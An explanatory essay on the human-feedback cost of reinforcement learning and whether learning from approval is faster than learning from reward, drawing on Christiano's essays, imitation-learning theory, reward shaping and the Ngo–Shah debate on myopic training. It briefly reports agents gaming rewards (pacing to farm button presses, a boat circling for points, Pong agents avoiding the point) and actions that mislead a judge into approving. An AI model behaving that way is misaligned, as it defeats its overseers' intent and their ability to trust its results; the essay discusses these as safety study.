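# How many human judgments reinforcement learning needs, and whether learning from approval can be faster than learning from reward

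## Why can a person not simply reward an agent at every step?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play Go and video games and to walk in physics simulators.

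Reinforcement learning suits games because they keep score, but many other tasks have no score that anyone knows how to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function. A person watching the robot can usually tell whether it is doing well, but rewarding every action would require too many human judgments.

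### The basic terms, in a corridor with five squares

In this example, an agent starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. Square 4 has a door, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. Square 0 is a pit and gives no reward. Reaching either one ends the attempt, which researchers call an episode. On the squares between, the agent can move left or right. Each move, together with the observation that follows it, is one environment step.

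A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. An untrained agent might toss a coin on every square, and that is a policy too, though a poor one. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with slight simplification, the return of a run of behaviour τ is

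R(τ) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent reaches the door on its fourth move and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If γ is 1, the return is simply 1. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return.

Take γ = 1 and the coin-tossing policy. The expected return from a square is then just the chance of reaching the door before the pit, which works out at 1/4 from square 1, 1/2 from square 2 and 3/4 from square 3. This number is the value of the square, V. A move to the right from square 2 lands the agent on square 3, so the expected return of that move, Q, is 3/4. A move to the left has a Q of 1/4. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two quantities,

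A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

or in words, how much better the action a is in situation s than what the current policy would do there on average. On square 2 the advantage of moving right is 3/4 − 1/2 = +1/4, and the advantage of moving left is −1/4. If the agent knew these numbers it could take the action with the positive advantage every time and walk straight to the door.

The agent does not know them and has to estimate them from returns. Suppose it moves right, left, right, right, and reaches the door. The return is 1. Three of the moves helped and one was a mistake, but the single reward at the end does not show which was which. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called the credit assignment problem, and the standard solution is to average over many episodes. Under the coin-tossing policy, an episode that opens with a move to the left still succeeds one time in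 four, and one that opens with a move to the right still fails one time in four, so the difference between the two moves shows up reliably only over repeated attempts. A few dozen episodes are enough for five squares, but a video game with thousands of moves needs vastly more.

The corridor's reward is also sparse, meaning that it comes rarely, in this case only at the end. Feedback that comes at most steps is called dense.

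### Three ways to learn, two of which share a name

In the corridor as described so far, the environment computes the reward and the agent does the credit assignment. That is reward-driven learning.

A person watching the agent in the corridor can see the door. She calls a step to the right good and a step to the left bad. She does not need to wait for the end of the episode, because her judgment already takes into account where the step leads. In approval-based learning, the agent is trained on judgments like these, so at each step it only has to choose the action she would judge best, without adding up future rewards.

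A learned reward lies between the two. People judge some samples of the agent's behaviour, most often by comparing two and picking the better one. Researchers fit a model to those judgments, the model supplies a reward for every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises it. People are no longer needed at that stage, but the credit assignment problem returns because the agent again pursues a sum of future rewards.

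Writers on the subject use "human feedback" for both approval and learned rewards, which causes much confusion. Kaufmann and colleagues separate the two. Their survey covers learned rewards, and they treat methods that learn directly from a trainer's signals as a separate, earlier line of work. Two often-mentioned methods of this earlier kind are TAMER, from 2009, and COACH, from 2017. TAMER interprets the trainer's signal as a sample of Q under the best possible policy, while COACH interprets it as a sample of the advantage under the agent's current policy. In the corridor, once the agent always moves right, it reaches the door every time, so V is 1 on every square and the advantage of moving right has dropped from 1/4 to 0. A trainer who stops praising the agent at that point is being consistent on COACH's interpretation, but on TAMER's the praise should have stayed the same.

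The same human judgments can teach an agent different behaviour depending on whether the algorithm treats them as approval or as reward. Suppose the trainer presses a button worth +1 for each step to the right and does nothing for a step to the left. An approval-based agent learns to step right and reaches the door. A reward-based agent instead maximises the discounted sum of the presses, with γ = 0.9. Walking straight to the door collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, after which the episode ends. Pacing back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so the agent paces and never opens the door. A result about "human feedback" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the algorithm used the judgments.

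### Why environment steps and human judgments need separate counts

The sample complexity of a method is the number of samples it needs to reach a given performance. In reward-driven learning, the only samples to count are environment steps, because each step automatically comes with a reward. When people supply the feedback, environment steps and human judgments must be counted separately, and the two counts can differ by a very large factor.

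Human labels also cost far more than training steps. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, console games from the 1970s and 1980s that have long served as a standard test. They estimated that the rented computing for one run of 50 million steps cost about $25, or one dollar for every two million steps. Even a cheap human label today, at around eight cents, costs as much as roughly 166,000 steps.

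A method can need few judgments but many environment steps, or the reverse. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model lets an agent learn from episodes that nobody has judged, because the model is trained on the judged episodes and then scores the rest. This reduces the number of judgments but takes more environment steps, which is excellent in a simulator but perhaps bad on a physical robot that wears out. Other algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly, which reduces the number of environment steps but does not determine how many judgments the agent needs. The claim that one way of learning is "faster" than another is therefore incomplete, because it could mean fewer steps, fewer judgments or less time, and a method may well do better on one of these and worse on the others.

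### What it would take to judge every step

Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the value estimates, was the standard approach to Atari by 2016, and it needed many steps. Christiano and colleagues ran a 2016 algorithm for 50 million steps per game. *Trial without Error* (2017), which studies people who oversee Atari agents and block their dangerous actions, assumes 100 million steps and concludes that no person could feasibly watch them all.

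If a person took one second to judge each step, training one agent on one game for 50 million steps would require about 13,900 hours of attention, or seven years at 2,000 working hours a year. A run of 100 million steps would require 14 years.

One second per judgment is probably too low, since the paid workers in the 2017 Atari study took three to five seconds for the average comparison. An Atari agent in that study acted about 15 times per second of play, so just watching the whole run at normal speed would take about 930 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks. Judging every step would take longer, because nobody can give fifteen separate verdicts a second.

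A small research project might have a few hours of human time for each agent, or at a stretch a working week. The share of steps that a person can judge in that time is

share = (3,600 × hours available) ÷ (number of steps × seconds per judgment).

For a run of 50 million steps this gives:

| Human time available | Share judged at 1 second each | Share judged at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 step in 13,900 | 1 step in 55,600 |
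| 5 hours | 1 step in 2,800 | 1 step in 11,100 |
| 40 hours | 1 step in 350 | 1 step in 1,400 |

A practical method therefore has to reduce the amount of human feedback by a factor of about one thousand to ten thousand, or somewhat less if the budget allows a full week. Christiano and colleagues similarly called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" and said the amount needed had to fall by several orders of magnitude. They reported a reduction of about three orders of magnitude by having people compare short clips.

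Better algorithms help, because an agent that learns from fewer steps needs fewer judgments. But even a tenfold improvement on the 2016 figure would still leave nearly 1,400 hours of judging at one second per step.

Kaufmann and colleagues add that a person's rewards would also have to arrive immediately, because the learning algorithm waits for them. The machine in the 2017 study completed its 50 million steps in about a day, or nearly 580 per second. If a person judged one step per second, the same run would take 579 days without a break. The algorithm also needs each reward as a number, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. A move that seemed worth 0.6 on Monday may well seem worth 0.4 on Thursday, when the agent has improved and the trainer's standards have risen.

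### What a judgment costs in 2026

One human judgment costs from about eight cents to about six dollars, depending mostly on who judges and how hard the question is.

Simple labels from ordinary members of the public are cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, paid $416 for labels on 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. It recruited people at £9 an hour through Prolific, a platform that finds research participants. Comparing two answers from a language model takes more reading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models for language models, estimated that each pair costs 10 to 70 cents, with trained annotators taking ten seconds to five minutes per pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used a higher figure of $1.30, which came from dividing a crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 in a 2022 report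 by the number of samples it bought. That figure is a guess at what similar data would cost to commission, and it covers only labour.

Specialists cost far more, and AI laboratories now buy a lot of their time. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gave an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers overall and $111 for those working through Mercor, a company that supplies doctors, lawyers and engineers to the laboratories. At the top end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported an advertised rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

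*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators on 100 items per dataset and found that a bare verdict took a little under a minute. At Mercor's average rate, each verdict costs about $1.70, and at the attorney's rate, a bit over $6.

None of these workers judged Atari moves, so their prices give only a sense of scale for the 50-million-step run. The judgments would cost about $4 million at 8.3 cents a step and $65 million at $1.30, compared with $25 for the computing.

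The obvious way to save money is to have a language model do the judging. The TikTok researchers paid about a tenth of a cent per label for this, and Banerjee and colleagues paid between one and two cents per sample, which included generating the text as well as judging it. Even at a tenth of a cent, judging every step of the Atari run would still cost $50,000. Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they could compare the two, and that human data caught up on helpfulness only with a budget roughly a hundred times larger. But a language model also graded these results. The researchers checked it against two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is reassuring, though 50 comparisons is a small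 sample and both annotators had co-written the paper.

### Why old judgments do not simply carry over

People might judge a large set of agent behaviour once, and researchers could then reuse those judgments to train many agents. Image classification also needs human labels, often in very large numbers, but this is practical because people label the pictures once and researchers then train any number of models on them.

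Paul Christiano, first author of the Atari study, explained in the Arbital essay *Efficient feedback* why judgments collected for one agent often don't help train another. A photograph of a cat is the same for every model, but behaviour depends on the agent that produces it. Where the space of possible outputs is large, a new algorithm will produce outputs that nobody has judged. Where the agent interacts with an environment, its actions also change what it meets next, so two agents end up in different situations and need judgments about different things. In the corridor, a thousand judgments of an agent that moves back and forth near square 1 would be of little use to an agent that has reached a room behind the door.

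Christiano's running example is a system that answers questions. One could train it on a stored collection of questions with answers written by people, but he saw several faults in this. A good answer gets no credit if it differs from the stored one, so the system learns to answer as a person would rather than in whatever way it could answer best. It will not learn to admit ignorance where a person would have known the answer, or to outdo the people who wrote the answers. And in a real conversation, users may respond to its mistakes with remarks that do not occur in the collection.

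The alternative is to let the system answer and have people score what it produces. This fixes those faults, but the scores apply only to one system at one stage of its training, so people have to keep scoring as its answers change. Christiano cared about this expense because he thought training methods with more human involvement tend to be better for keeping AI systems under control, and that their cost puts them at a disadvantage against methods that involve people less.

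The 2017 Atari study supports the argument. Agents whose feedback all came from the start of training did badly, and on Pong some of them learned to keep the ball in play without trying to win the point. Stored judgments have worked better with language models. Banerjee and colleagues trained three different base models on the same existing collections of human preferences, and with enough data the models generally improved. However, a small amount of the stored summarisation data made one of the three worse than it had been with no training, and it took thousands more samples to recover. Judgments can therefore carry over between systems that behave somewhat alike, but it would be risky to rely on this for an agent whose behaviour changes completely during training.

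Christiano listed three techniques that might reduce the amount of human feedback needed. In one, which he called learning to give feedback, a second system, the evaluator, learns to predict the ratings people would give. The evaluator trains the first system while both keep learning. He thought comparisons may work better than scores for this, because people want to become stricter as the system improves. Absolute scores would then need constant adjustment, whereas a judgment that one answer is better than another stays true. Another technique is active learning, in which researchers ask people to judge the cases likely to be most informative. The last is semi-supervised learning, which combines a small amount of human feedback with plentiful data that has no feedback. He also advised researchers to experiment with the form of the feedback rather than accept the usual question-and-answer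 format.

### How to need fewer judgments

The work that followed has pursued three remedies, which overlap with Christiano's list without matching it exactly.

The most common solution is to generalise from few judgments. A model fitted to thousands of human judgments can score millions of steps that no person will see. The evaluator in Christiano's essay is such a model, and so is a learned reward. *Trial without Error* applied a similar idea to safety. A person blocked the agent's dangerous actions for a while, then a second program learned to imitate the person and took over. The paper also documented serious difficulties in scaling the scheme up. Any such model can be wrong about situations unlike those it learned from, and an agent in training keeps encountering new ones.

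Researchers can also choose their questions more carefully. If an agent already avoids the pit every time, another judgment about the pit is wasted. A typical method fits several reward models to the same judgments and asks people about the cases where the models' predictions differ most. However, Christiano and colleagues found that their crude version of this method hurt performance on some tasks. Researchers can choose whom to ask, too. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes statistical models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, so that the value of a question depends on who answers it. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a large gain in data efficiency for language models from an algorithm that updates both the reward model and the language model as people's choices come in.

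The remaining possibility is to get more information from each answer. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit. A ranking of four clips has 24 possible outcomes and so carries up to 4.6 bits, although it takes longer to give. Kaufmann and colleagues describe even richer forms of feedback, such as reward sketching, in which a person draws a curve over a recording to show how well things are going at each moment. Richer feedback can take much longer, however. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* needed a minute to give a verdict and about five more to talk through their reasons. If time is the only consideration, an agent has to learn as much from one explained verdict as from six unexplained ones to justify asking for the explanation.

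The amount of behaviour each judgment covers also matters. Judging a whole episode gives the person plenty of context, but leaves the agent to work out which steps deserve credit, a problem known as credit assignment. A verdict on a single step is much easier to learn from, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it is often tedious or impractical to give. Approval-based learning uses single-step verdicts in the hope that the easier learning will justify the tedium.

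## Why might approval teach faster than reward?

Approval might teach faster than reward because the judge has already done the credit assignment that a reward-driven agent has to do for itself. An agent trained on her judgments faces a supervised learning problem, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. Supervised learning is usually much easier than reinforcement learning.

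An approval-based agent learns a function M(s, a), the judge's approval of action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest M. If M ranks the actions in the same order as their true long-term values, the agent should end up behaving as well as a reward-driven one. But the return that follows an action depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so it is noisy and its average shifts whenever the policy changes, while approval by a fixed standard stays the same.

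If a judge can correctly rank actions by their long-term consequences, an agent should need fewer samples to learn from her judgments than from the task's own reward. The saving depends on the task and can range from nothing to very large.

### A tree with a million leaves

Suppose an agent starts at the root of a tree and chooses left or right 20 times. It ends at one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, and only one of them gives a reward.

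When a reward-driven agent fails, it learns only that one leaf is empty. Even if it never tries the same leaf twice, it needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward, or 10.5 million environment steps. If the reward is equally likely to be at any leaf, no algorithm that learns from reward alone can do better, because finding one leaf empty doesn't show which of the remaining leaves has the reward.

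With a judge who knows the way, the agent can reach the reward in its first episode. At each choice the agent proposes a direction and she answers yes or no. If she answers no, the other direction must be right, so 20 judgments are enough. Each judgment rules out half of the remaining leaves, whereas a failed episode without her rules out only one. If she comments only after the agent has moved, the agent has to start a new episode after each wrong turn. It then needs 11 episodes on average, but still only 20 judgments.

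Real judges make mistakes. Suppose that each judgment is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that the agent asks n times about each choice and follows the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the chance that the majority is wrong:

P(wrong majority) ≤ exp(−2n·(0.9 − 0.5)²) = exp(−0.32n).

With 19 judgments per choice, this comes to 0.0023. Over 20 choices, which take 380 judgments, the total risk is at most 20 × 0.0023, or 4.6%. The inequality overestimates the risk. By exact calculation, nine judgments per choice, or 180 in all, are enough to bring the total risk down to 1.8%.

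Independence is a strong assumption, though. A judge who wrongly believes that the ninth turn goes left will probably make the same mistake all 19 times. The agent will then never find the reward, whereas the reward-driven agent would eventually find it.

Needing fewer samples also doesn't always mean spending less. At the prices in the previous section, a blind search of a tree 20 choices deep takes 10.5 million steps in a cheap simulator and costs about $5, while 380 human judgments at 8.3 cents each cost about $32. At 30 choices deep, the search takes 16 billion steps and costs about $8,000, while some 600 judgments cost about $50. The search becomes more expensive because the number of steps roughly doubles with each added choice, while the number of judgments grows roughly in line with the depth of the tree.

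### The same choices in a corridor

A different example is a corridor of 20 cells with a reward at the far end. Each cell has two buttons. One opens the way to the next cell and the other sends the agent back to the start. There are again 2²⁰ ways to choose one button per cell, and only one leads straight to the reward.

This time a systematic agent doesn't need a judge. It remembers which button sent it back from each cell and presses the other one next time. It presses the wrong button at most once per cell, so it fails at most 20 times, and ten times on average. Even in the worst case it reaches the reward within 230 steps, which cost about a hundredth of a cent, so twenty human judgments would save almost nothing.

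The reward is equally rare in the two problems, but in the corridor each mistake shows up separately and immediately, while a failure in the tree shows only that at least one of 20 choices was wrong. Approval therefore teaches faster than reward when mistakes stay hidden until late but the judge can spot them earlier. A game in which a character dies on touching an enemy is closer to the corridor, while a long proof that fails because of a bad choice of method on the first page is closer to the tree.

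How much faster approval looks also depends on the agent it is compared with. An agent that pressed the corridor's buttons at random would need about 2.1 million steps on average to get 20 right in a row. Approval looks far faster than that, even though an agent with a little memory would have done nearly as well.

### What theorists have proved about learning from an expert

The closest formal results come from interactive imitation learning, in which a program acts and an expert shows it what she would have done in the same situations. Naming the best action is as informative as approving or disapproving of a proposed one when there are two possible actions, and more informative when there are many.

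The simplest way to imitate someone is to record her and train a program to predict her actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this often goes badly. The program makes a mistake, lands in a situation the expert never visited, and makes more mistakes there. If a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

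Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the program act and asks the expert for the right action in every situation it reaches. It adds her answers to all the earlier ones, retrains the program and repeats. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself meets, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10. If the expert can correct any mistake at a cost of at most 2, uTε is only 0.2. In the tree, a wrong turn forfeits only the reward of 1, so u is 1 and the bound is 20ε, the same calculation that gave the 4.6% above.

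These guarantees require an expert who can answer in any situation, including odd ones she would never have got into. The program must be capable of agreeing with her most of the time, and the proof needs a mathematically well-behaved measure of error, which deep neural networks do not provide. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u grows with T and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The proof for finite data also requires on the order of u²T² episodes. For 100 steps and u = 1, that is about 10,000 episodes and a million labels, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis could reduce the number of episodes to the order of T.

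DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert can only go straight on, which is very easy to imitate. A program trained only to agree with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

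AggreVaTe addresses this problem by learning how much each action costs. The program drives until a random moment and tries some action, and then the expert takes over and finishes the task. The cost from that moment on estimates Q, the action's value when the expert does the rest. This is close to what a good judge of single actions provides, since it ranks the actions and shows how much a bad one matters. The guarantee has a similar form to DAgger's. After enough rounds, the learned policy costs at most Tε more than the expert's, where ε is now the average extra cost per step that even the best available policy incurs.

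Ross and Bagnell also describe a way for this to fail. Two roads lead to a goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a long, safe one. Only the expert can drive the ridge. She assigns it the higher value because she does well there, so the program takes it and falls off. A judge who approves of what would be wise for herself could cause the same accident. To avoid this, she would have to judge what is wise for the learner, and experiments have found that people do change their feedback with the learner's behaviour.

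*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) quantifies the gap in speed between imitation and reinforcement learning. It measures speed by regret, the total amount by which a learner's costs exceed the expert's over N episodes, and assumes that the expert is optimal. Its main example is a binary tree much like the one above, with random costs at the leaves. The paper proves that the regret of any reinforcement learning algorithm grows at least like √(SN), where S is the number of positions in the tree. A learner that can ask for the expert's exact action values has a regret of order ln S, however many episodes it runs, because one question at the root is enough to rule out half the tree.

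For 20 choices, S is about 2.1 million, so √S is about 1,450 and ln S is about 15. If the values are noisy, such as those from letting the expert finish an episode once, a learner can no longer safely discard half the tree after one answer. Its regret again grows with √N, but multiplied by about 80 instead of 1,450, ignoring constants and allowing a 5% chance that the bound fails.

The result is weaker outside the tree. For general problems with H steps, A actions and S situations, the paper's bound for imitation is smaller than the best-known kind of bound for reinforcement learning by a factor of roughly √(HAS). With 100 steps, four actions and 10,000 situations, that factor is 2,000. Both bounds are upper limits, so this shows only that the guarantees differ by that much, whereas the lower limit in the tree applies to every reinforcement learning algorithm.

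The experimental results are consistent with this. In Acrobot, a simulation in which a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright, a new policy almost never earned any reward within the 200 steps allowed, and the reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in six out of ten trials. The imitating program ended up 5.8% better than its expert. On a task of working out the structure of handwritten algebra, imitation scored 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for reinforcement learning from scratch. However, neither expert was a person answering questions. The Acrobot expert was a network that had itself learned by reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't count that training against the imitating program. The algebra expert used the correct answers in the dataset.

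### Approval as a perfectly shaped reward

Treating the expert's values as extra reward is another way to see what they save. Adding rewards along the way to guide a learner is called reward shaping. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that early attempts at this changed the best policy in unpredictable and harmful ways. This happened to the agent that paced between squares 2 and 3 to collect button presses.

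Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is always safe. One gives each situation a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The best policies stay the best whatever potential one chooses. With γ = 1, for example, an agent that walks in a loop loses as much potential as it gains, so it has no reason to pace. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any other change can lead to a worse policy in some environment.

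A safe potential need not be a helpful one. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, show what happens with the ideal choice, in which Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy. In the original five-square corridor with γ = 0.9, the best policy always walks right, so squares 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The shaped rewards are then:

| Square | Move right | Move left |
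|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.19 |

These numbers are the advantages of the moves under the best policy. An agent can now ignore the future and take the move with the higher number on each square. The worst move is from square 1 into the pit, which the agent cannot undo. Pacing between squares 2 and 3 earns 0 in one direction and loses 0.19 in the other, so even an agent that adds up future rewards will walk to the door. If a judge's approvals were exactly these numbers, it would not matter whether the algorithm treated them as approval or as reward.

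A reinforcement learning agent spends many of its samples estimating values. Approval saves the agent this work only because the judge estimates the values instead.

A judge's estimates will also be somewhat off, and an agent that looks only one step ahead has no way to correct them. Sun and colleagues show that if the estimates are wrong by ε, such an agent can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ) in return. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10, out of a highest possible return of 100 if no single reward exceeds 1. The loss is this large when the errors reverse the order of two actions, which even small errors can do when the actions are close in value.

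Their solution is to let the agent add up real rewards for k steps and use the judge's values only for what comes after. The limit on the loss then falls to the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), or about 0.9 for k = 10 in the same example. Changing k moves the agent between approval-based learning (k = 1), where it relies on the judge for everything beyond the next step, and reward-driven learning (unlimited k), where it does all the credit assignment itself. If the task has a reward the agent can observe, looking a few steps ahead could well be the best compromise for a judge who is good but imperfect.

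### Who has to predict the consequences?

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, publicly debated whether shifting this work to the judge made sense. Ngo criticised proposals for "myopic" training, in which an agent maximises only the feedback on its next action. Much of the debate was about safety, but it began with whether such training could compete with ordinary reinforcement learning.

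Ngo pointed out that approval and reward are interchangeable on paper. For any approval function M, the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

has the same best policy, where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. In the corridor, if M is the true long-term value, moving right from square 2 has an M of 0.9 and the best move on square 3 has an M of 1. The formula gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is correct, since nothing happens until the agent reaches the door.

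Ngo conceded that the agent would learn more slowly after such a conversion, because it would have to do credit assignment across time again. He added that he would think better of myopic training if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Shah went further and asked why anyone who already had approvals would convert them. The agent would have to redo work the judge had already done, and it would have to learn from a target that changes with its own estimates when it could use supervised learning on a fixed one.

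Ngo's main objection was that myopic training requires the judge to evaluate an action before seeing its results. If an agent sends an email, the judge has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, she can give a reward of zero, wait for the reply and reward the agent then. The algorithm will pass the credit back to the email, so she only needs to recognise a good outcome. Ngo also gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A few lines of code can check who won a game, but judging each move would have required people who understood AlphaGo's moves better than anyone did. He thought this would have set the project back by years or decades.

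Shah replied that the judge can also wait, watching the whole episode before approving or disapproving of each action in it. This changes little, because most deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't use the rewards until the episode ends anyway. Ngo agreed that waiting removes some of the handicap, and called it "semi-myopia", but he thought it gave up part of the safety benefit. If a series of actions misleads the judge into thinking the result is wonderful, she will approve of every action in the series, just as a reward at the end would have reinforced them all.

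Shah said that when consequences take decades, somebody has to predict them under either method. He would rather it were a person, possibly with the agent's help, than an agent whose idea of "good" nobody can check. He also thought that small errors in a reward are more dangerous than small errors in approval. For example, a boat-racing agent learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person judging its actions would not have approved of. Shah granted that a person giving rewards would probably have prevented this too, but said that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards. Ngo doubted that this would hold for agents capable enough to compete with those trained in the ordinary way. Google DeepMind researchers later tested the trade-off between safety and performance with MONA, a training method they published in 2025.

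By the end, Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that they differed on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo thought people mostly can't when the agent is capable of new strategies. The judge would have to predict the outcome and decide how good it was, and it would be easier to look at the actual outcome. Shah thought people act mostly on habits and rules of thumb, and consult predictions only when something is new. He also expected the judge to be more capable than the agent, for instance because she has AI assistants. Ngo had been assuming a more capable judge too, and said the answer would depend on how such assistance works in practice.

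Paul Christiano had earlier argued, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, that to guide an AI system's behaviour a judge must know everything the system knows, but need not know more. If an agent has to choose between two boxes and doesn't know which one contains a diamond, the judge doesn't need to know either. By this standard, a judge can guide an agent that is still learning the basics even if she could not predict the final outcome. AlphaGo remains a hard case, because it came to know more about Go than any available judge.

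The kind of task also matters. Evan Hubinger, who joined the exchange, considered a related method in which a system imitates a person working with AI help. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) thought it likely that imitating human language could provide a rich enough signal to learn general decision-making from few examples, but not fine motor control. Approval probably has similar limits, because a person who can explain why an argument is weak still cannot say which of two tiny changes in the force on a robot's joint is better.

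### Is it cheaper to learn what people want?

Even with a capable judge, approval might be the wrong thing to learn, because a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. "Reach the door" is much shorter than a list of the right move in every square of a large building. Christiano's *Learn policies or goals?*, on Arbital, discusses this objection. Some researchers had told him that an agent could learn a goal from fewer examples and then use its knowledge of the world to work out the actions. They said that plenty of data about the world and human aims already exists, whereas feedback on individual decisions takes a lot of human effort to collect.

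Christiano replied that an agent trained on approval can also learn goals, as a way of winning approval. In his example, you have to please an alien overseer. One sensible strategy is to watch the aliens, infer what they value from their behavior (inverse reinforcement learning), and then help them get it. Over the long run, an approval-based agent should do at least as well as this strategy, because it can use the strategy whenever it has nothing better.

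The agent would then need few judgments, because it would learn from ordinary observation how the world works and what people seem to want. The judgments would only have to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes she wants. In the corridor, an agent that already knows what doors are for might only need to see her approve of two or three steps to the right, and could work out the rest.

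Christiano argued that approval is useful even if the agent infers goals, because an inferred goal is only an approximation. An agent that pursues approval can depart from the inferred goal when it predicts that people would object to the result. He also considered the objection that such an agent can never make better decisions than its judge, and again proposed giving the judge AI assistants.

Christiano's argument makes it plausible that a few judgments could be enough, because the agent already has a good model of the world and of people, learned from other data. In the tree, by contrast, 20 judgments were enough because each one settled a choice. Christiano's agent also has to plan how to reach the goal it infers, so it does some of the credit assignment by planning, which uses computing time but no further judgments. An Atari agent that starts from nothing has no such model, but a language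 model trained on a large part of the internet might. That would make the language model the better candidate for Christiano's argument.

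## How many judgments does theory say are needed?

In the tree, an expert who knew the right path needed to give only 20 answers. Most people can't report the value of an action, but they can say which of two options they prefer, and most of the recent theory is about what an agent can learn from such comparisons. The number of comparisons the agent needs depends heavily on how far apart the options are and on which pairs it asks about.

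### The Bradley-Terry model

To prove anything, a theorist has to assume how a person's answers relate to what she wants. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden reward r and sets the probability that she prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the rewards are equal, she chooses each option half the time. She chooses the better option 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and 90% of the time when it is 2.2, which is as reliable as the fallible judge in the tree. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. The judge's consistency also sets the unit of reward. When a paper in this field assumes a wide range of rewards, it also assumes that the judge finds some choices extremely easy.

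A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If the better option wins 55% of the time and the agent has no idea which one is better, a single answer carries about 0.007 bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the majority of n answers is wrong is at most exp(−2n·0.05²), so about 600 comparisons are enough to identify the better option with 95% confidence. A closer calculation gives about 270. With either method, halving a small gap between the win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number needed.

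### Why the size of a large gap is hard to learn

If the gap is 8, the worse option wins only one comparison in about 2,980, so a single answer almost certainly shows which option is better but very little about how much better. With a gap of 9, the worse option would win one in about 8,100. If the better option wins a thousand comparisons in a row, either gap is still plausible.

The table gives the number of comparisons needed for 95% confidence. The last column uses a standard approximation, n ≈ (1.96/0.5)² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the better option wins.

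| Reward gap | Better option wins | To learn which is better | To learn the gap to within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 270 | 60 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 150 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1 | 870 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1 | 46,000 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 1 | 2.5 million |

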